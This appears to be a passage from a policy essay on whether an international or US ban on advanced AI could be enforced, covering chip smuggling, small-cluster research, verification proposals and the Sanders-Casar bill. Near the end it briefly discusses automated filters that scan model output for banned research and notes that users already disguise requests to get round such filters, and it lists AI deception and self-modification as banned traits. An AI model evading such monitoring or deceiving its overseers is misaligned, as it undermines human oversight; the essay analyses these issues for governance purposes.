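American export controls offer a partial test of whether governments can keep track of chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have got around the restrictions on a large scale.

In the most detailed estimate, *Diversion and resale* (2026), the research group Epoch AI calculates that computing capacity equivalent to 660,000 H100 chips was smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3 percent of the world's. Epoch AI calculated the total in two ways. It first used indictments and press reports of diverted chips, adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases. It then multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by their likely sales. The medians, about 530,000 and 700,000, are reasonably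 close, but both calculations depend on guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected. For example, Epoch AI assumed that between 10 and 80 percent of diversion comes to light. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had earlier estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS 2025).

More evidence appeared in 2026. According to a September analysis listed on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reported that Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August, including a senior Nvidia manager, over 130 advanced servers. US officials accused a company owner of using false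 paperwork and shipments through third countries to send China more than $300 million worth of servers, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026). The allegations in both criminal cases are unproven.

These amounts are alarming for a ban. At the speed assumed above, 1 percent of Epoch AI's middle estimate, or 6,600 chips, could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in less than two days if someone gathered them in one building. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of untracked chips, so a share of 3 percent of the world's supply is not reassuring.

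The export controls are harder to enforce than the draft agreement would be, though. Selling these chips is legal inside China, whose government did not agree to the American rules and has good reason to want the hardware. Under the draft, China would be a member with a duty to find them. The export controls also lacked the monitoring from factory to installation that the draft requires. The cases show that investigators often catch smugglers eventually, and Epoch AI notes that catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments. This helps to recover unused chips, but it comes too late if someone has already trained a prohibited model on them.

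Delaying a ban makes it harder to enforce. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of newly sold AI chips was doubling every nine months, so each year of delay adds far more computing power for enforcers to find than the year before.

### Research on a few chips

Even perfect tracking would not be enough, because better training methods let developers get the same capability from less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and 16 chips could train it in a week. Eventually consumer computers could train it, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. They also worry about sudden jumps and about new approaches to AI that need few chips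 from the start.

The draft therefore restricts research on making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal. A few months earlier, one of the draft's four authors had studied whether limits on chips could replace a ban on research. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he estimated the total computation in the original paper's experiments and the capacity of the hardware used.

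Barnett concluded that a cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half the innovations. His table roughly supports this, but it gives hardware figures for only 23 of the 36. Of those, 13 or 14 fit within the cap, depending on rounding. Nine of the 13 innovations without a figure took more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which would have kept eight H100s busy for about three months or longer, so the researchers probably used more chips than that. The cap would therefore probably have ruled out between a half and a little under two thirds of the 36.

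The figures for total computation are more complete and are stronger evidence against relying on chip limits alone. Twenty-four of the 36 innovations took less than 10^22 FLOP, an amount the draft would not monitor, and none took as much as 10^24. The 24 include the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Its inventors used eight older chips that together had less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100, and a single H100 could repeat all their published experiments in about eleven hours. McGinnis's garage is a fair description of the equipment they needed, though not of the talent.

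These numbers leave out failed experiments and most of the later work confirming that ideas hold up in large models, so the actual amounts of computation were higher. Among innovations that took significant computation, the amount also grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett calculated that if the trends continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would involve about 1,000 H100s, and a cap would then have more effect. But researchers with few chips would learn to use them more carefully, and he thinks a strict cap might steer them toward methods that suit small systems.

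### Discoveries that pay off at scale

An innovation that takes little computation to discover may still take a lot to use. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, separated methods that help models of any size from methods that help mainly large ones. They trained small language models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Three methods from the first group, combined, cut the computation needed by a factor of 3.5 in the smaller model and 1.8 in the larger one. Two methods from the second group made the smaller model less efficient and had little effect on the larger one's efficiency. Sanderson and colleagues concluded that limits on hardware would slow progress without stopping it. Two model sizes are limited evidence, however, and the first group's smaller benefit in the larger model suggests that the division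 between the groups is not clean.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) strengthens the reply. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from small models and measured the difference, they could explain less than a tenfold gain, and other published results added less than another factor of ten. Most of the rest seemed to come from two changes that matter more as models grow. These were the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one word at a time, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Together they made up 88 percent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

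A gain of less than 100-fold over eleven years is at most about 1.5-fold a year. At that pace, someone hiding 16 chips would have to wait at least eleven years, rather than four, before the chips could do in a week what now takes 10^24 FLOP. The true wait may well be somewhere in between, because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from models far smaller than those the draft would restrict.

The old objection has therefore lost much of its force against a ban on large training runs, which are expensive and hard to hide. The remaining danger from such runs comes mainly from governments and from chips that have already gone missing. The objection keeps most of its force against a ban on research. Scher and colleagues admit that a project on a new approach to AI might involve only "a few researchers and commonly available hardware". Such a group could discover something as important as the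 transformer without having the chips to exploit it. The discovery would become dangerous if it reached someone with a large cluster, such as a government that had decided to leave the agreement.

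## Whether a research ban could be enforced: the dispute of 2026

In June 2026 Steven Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, revived the old objection almost unchanged, arguing that no government or treaty can hold back the development of advanced AI worldwide. In *Regulating AI Development*, a working paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, Koonin (2026) accepts rules on how people use AI within a country but opposes controls on building it, even controls much milder than a ban.

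He thinks that states abandon agreements once compliance becomes burdensome, and that AI offers them military power as well as money. He also expects voters to tire of a policy that deprives them of better cancer diagnosis and faster drug development. His main argument is that inspectors would have nothing to look for. Nuclear weapons need enrichment plants and fissile material. Biological weapons leave fewer traces, but companies that synthesize DNA can screen their orders. He writes that AI development "provides nothing equivalent". A data center training a language model looks like one that serves advertisements, the methods are published, and for a determined actor "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice".

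### How much a cloud account buys

Koonin's own example is a model with 70 billion parameters. He says that nobody could tell its training on a rented cluster from a weather forecast. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. With 20 tokens per parameter, a usual minimum for efficient training, the sum is:

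- 20 × 70 billion = 1.4 trillion tokens
- 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion = about 6 × 10^23 FLOP

At the speed assumed earlier for the H100, this takes about 160,000 chip-hours, which is a week on 1,000 chips or about 14 months on 16. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $330,000. Few credit cards have a limit that high, and the cloud company would know who had rented the chips. The resulting model would be far behind the best models of 2026.

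Koonin is right that the workload is hard to identify from outside the building. The MIRI agreement's drafters were also unsure whether anyone could find a cluster of about 1,000 chips. But frontier training needs far more chips, in buildings that satellites can see, so Koonin's claim that there is "no facility to inspect" is wrong for the largest training runs. He also concludes that AI has no physical chokepoint because the chips are sold commercially, but he does not discuss how few companies make them.

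The objection is much closer to the truth for small experiments. About half the innovations in Barnett's study needed fewer than eight H100s, and a researcher who owns that many does not need a cloud account.

Koonin's alternatives include confidential government access to the records of American laboratories, defenses against misuse, and American leadership in AI. He also favors narrow treaties, for example on AI that designs biological weapons, which he considers easier to verify because the harmful use is distinct from the beneficial ones. That distinction may help countries agree on a treaty, but violations would still be hard to detect, because if people can hide AI development in a bedroom, they can also hide a model that designs pathogens there.

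### Looking for banned research

Also in June, Aaron Scher of MIRI, one of the drafters of its agreement, took up the part of the problem where Koonin's case is best. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, asked how governments could check compliance with a ban on research, and left open which research to ban. He considered three kinds of violator:

- governments with secret projects and perhaps secret data centers
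- established AI companies, which are very capable but known to the authorities and mostly law-abiding
- rogue academics and other researchers with few resources, who would probably progress slowly unless they found a new approach to AI

Scher lists 28 mechanisms against them, in four groups. He says five of the mechanisms, including training researchers in the rules, are not verification in the usual sense.

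| Target | Number | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Paying and protecting whistleblowers | Needs an insider willing to talk |
| Declared organizations | 12 | Full-time auditors on site | Misses work done elsewhere |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training code for new methods | Misses undeclared chips |
| Spread of models and knowledge | 3 | Keeping models that can do AI research from leaking | Company security is unlikely to stop a capable state |

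Most of the ideas have precedents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret government project would pay no penalties, so the rewards would need another source of funding. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The model for resident auditors is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. For searches, he points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a member cannot refuse a short-notice inspection. That is stricter than the MIRI draft, where either superpower can block an inspection. However, no country has ever requested a short-notice inspection under the convention.

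Checking training code is meant to stop anyone with a large cluster from exploiting a small group's discovery. Developers would have to submit the code they use to train models on monitored chips, and reviewers would look for methods that were unknown when the ban began. A group with a secret discovery then could not use the large legal clusters without exposing itself. It could still use a large secret cluster, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

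He also estimates how many people the authorities would have to watch. His estimates range from thousands, if only technical staff at the leading companies count, to tens of millions, if every software engineer does. Scher settles on tens of thousands. Few people have the skills to advance the frontier, which is the best answer to the objection that a researcher could do the work in any garage.

A ban would also deter many researchers. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but he calls the figure speculative and gives no calculation for it. It also depends on whether people believe that the authorities will enforce the law. Still, the writers who warned that research would go underground offered no number. If there were 30,000 researchers before the ban, the equivalent of 300 to 3,000 would remain. That is a severe cut, but eight people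 wrote the paper that introduced the transformer. Those who remained would also be the least law-abiding, as Kurzweil feared.

Losing nine in ten researchers might slow discovery by less than a factor of ten, because many researchers now duplicate each other's work. But an underground group would have few colleagues to learn from and few chips for large tests. Scher notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so such a group would often not know which of its discoveries would work at larger scale.

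Scher concedes that clusters of about eight H100s are "effectively undetectable", and knows of no method that could reliably find them all. He is uncertain how easily countries could verify a research ban, and warns that governments could misuse some of the mechanisms for political repression. Koonin and Scher therefore agree that small clusters could escape detection, but disagree about how much someone could achieve with one and whether the people involved are easier to find than their machines.

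### Inspectors inside the laboratories

In August 2026, the AI Frontiers guest commentary *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposed that the United States and China place inspectors in each other's leading AI companies. Under this "whole-lab inspection", inspectors could walk through offices and data centers, question employees, and read internal messages, code and records of chip use, but they could not change anything. Most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, so much of the monitoring equipment exists.

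AI Frontiers argues that people can monitor chip use now by reading the work logs. Inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most computing power and ask what each one is for. This answers the common objection that a slowdown must wait for devices that can monitor chips without revealing trade secrets and that a hostile government cannot fool. For declared laboratories the reply is convincing, and it also answers Koonin's weather forecast example, because someone with the code can see whether a program forecasts the weather.

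The drawback is that each country's inspectors would learn the other's best methods. According to the commentary, this would change little, since spies can steal them anyway. But inspection could then help a government that planned to cheat, which could pass those methods to a secret project.

To find projects outside the declared laboratories, the commentary relies on chip companies' production and sales records, satellite images and electricity use. It claims that audits of suppliers would let the two countries "confidently measure the number of chips that exist". But that count would not show where the chips are, and audits starting now would not locate those already smuggled into China. The commentary aims to find only large hidden projects and proposes no measures against the small clusters that worry Scher.

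### When AI does the research

Finding and deterring tens of thousands of researchers makes sense only while people do the research. The leading companies are trying to automate that work, and Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

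This makes a covert project harder to find. Anyone with the files can copy an AI that does research, and small models run on consumer hardware. Most AI research today needs both experts and chips, but with capable enough AI it would need only chips. A secret project might then employ so few people that there would be nobody to blow the whistle, fall for a sting operation or give a revealing interview. Scher trusts whistleblowers and intelligence gathering most against covert projects, and at least whistleblowers would become much less useful.

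Automation also makes declared work easier to monitor. Constant surveillance of scientists' thoughts and conversations would be intolerable in a free country, but few people object to it on an AI's behalf. An automated filter could scan everything a model writes on a monitored chip and flag banned research. Users might disguise their requests, as they already do to get around other filters, or run models on unmonitored chips. Because running a model takes relatively few chips, a filter that covered most of the world's supply could still miss a lot of banned research.

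Automation probably helps violators more than enforcers once a model capable of serious research has leaked or a developer has published it. Until then, keeping the model's files secure would do more to enforce a ban than any search for hidden laboratories.

Falling costs add to the problem, but they are easy to misread. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That estimate covers the cost of running a finished model, not of training it, and a developer can make a model cheap to run by spending more on its training or by training it on a larger model's output. The MIRI drafters cited a threefold yearly saving for training. If training costs fell 13-fold a year instead, the time before 16 chips could do the work of a prohibited run in a week would be less than half as long, but Epoch AI's estimate is not evidence that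 training costs fall that fast.

The falling cost of running AI matters for automated research, because someone with a fixed budget could run many more AI systems as researchers each year. Someone using chips that are already hidden would gain less, since part of the fall in cost comes from newer hardware. An effective ban on research and new models would also slow the fall in cost.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

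Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. It has not become law. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, but Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, gave it little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress.

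The definition of superintelligence changed between the sponsors' first summary and the bill as introduced. The summary (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*) covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, which is close to Sotala and Yampolskiy's definition of AGI. The introduced bill covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Both versions also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

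The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. An administration could presumably prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. After the pause, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. People who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty".

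Goertzel and Pitt had denied that anyone could draw a line between narrow AI and AGI. The bill's limit of 10^25 operations is one kind of line that clearly works, because a developer can work out in advance which side a training run falls on. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s would reach the limit in about 12 days, and 16 H100s in about 20 years. This does not show that systems just below the limit are safe, and the MIRI draft prohibits training altogether at a tenth of that limit.

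The other lines depend on what a system can do, and they are much worse. Under the bill, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include a system's ability to deceive humans, to modify its own functions and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes another, the ability "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

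Reason points out that the sponsors' own press release described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI", which would mean the bill outlaws systems already in use. The criticism is sound, and it is awkward for Casar, who said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. Read literally, the ban on precursor traits would make the leading systems illegal, so the pause would be almost pointless for them.

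Better drafting could fix part of this, for instance by requiring a measured level of performance. But regulators would still have to show that a system lacked a forbidden ability, and Scher notes that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, likewise called the proposal naive about how hard it is to measure AI performance. He supports a new agency and is open to a temporary pause.

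The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) called a ban on advances in AI a "profound mistake" because it would give up medical progress, productivity and lower costs. How much would be lost again depends on how the ban is drafted. A bill limited to larger training runs would let people keep the systems they already have, while a literal ban on the precursor traits might take those away too.

### A ban in one country

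Marcus also called a permanent, unilateral ban "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". Hughes had similarly claimed in 2001 that outlawing a technology moves it to other countries. The bill addresses this by making it American policy to seek international agreements, work with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. But both the ban and the pause would take effect without waiting for an agreement. Roll Call reported that when others objected to a mandatory pause without an agreement, Casar replied that voluntary commitments are "not how this works in any other industry". His reply is a good argument against letting companies regulate themselves, but it does not address foreign competition.

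Foreign developers would certainly continue for a while, and the MIRI drafters expected a Chinese company to catch up within months. Moving the American work abroad would be harder than Hughes or Koonin suggest. Koonin says that a laboratory could relocate or publish its models. It could move its researchers but not its data centers, and export controls could limit the chips available abroad. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that China had only about a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025. A unilateral ban would therefore probably end the United States' lead and slow the world's progress, at least until other countries built more capacity.

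The foreign-policy clause depends on a president willing to use it. In the week the sponsors introduced the bill, President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and repeated his opposition to what he called a globalist scheme to control AI.

### Free speech and a narrower ban

American courts might stop a research ban before enforcement became a problem. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, compared two policies, licensing AI models and classifying AI research as secret. Stopping researchers from publishing would be a prior restraint, which blocks speech before it happens. Courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The government would probably have trouble showing that the threat is immediate, because experts still dispute the danger and cannot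 say when it would arrive.

The Atomic Energy Act provides a precedent for secrecy, since it classifies information about nuclear weapons design by default. But a federal district court held in 1996 that encryption software written for academic research was speech, although the decision does not bind other courts. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind AI models but not the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They expect licensing to survive more easily than classification. In its notice for the retitled paper, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark 2025), MIRI calls the analysis a starting point because the subject is outside its team's expertise.

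The Sanders and Casar bill restricts systems rather than publications, so it is probably easier to defend than a ban on research. But it would also allow someone to discover a better training method on a few chips and publish it for developers in other countries to use.

Since September, attention has shifted to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) reported that Representative Ro Khanna planned broader AI legislation that would include a temporary ban. In an interview released on November 11, Casar called a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement an important priority for the next Congress and thought it might attract Republican support. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill. According to Reason, that bill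 uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

A definition would have to separate AI that designs its successor from AI that helps a programmer, and companies already use AI for many tasks in between. Whole-lab inspection suggests that a law could limit how long AI agents work without supervision, limit how much computing power a company devotes to its own AI workers, and forbid AI to start training runs. Inspectors could check all of this in a laboratory that let them in, but they would have no way to check someone running research agents on a few unregistered chips.
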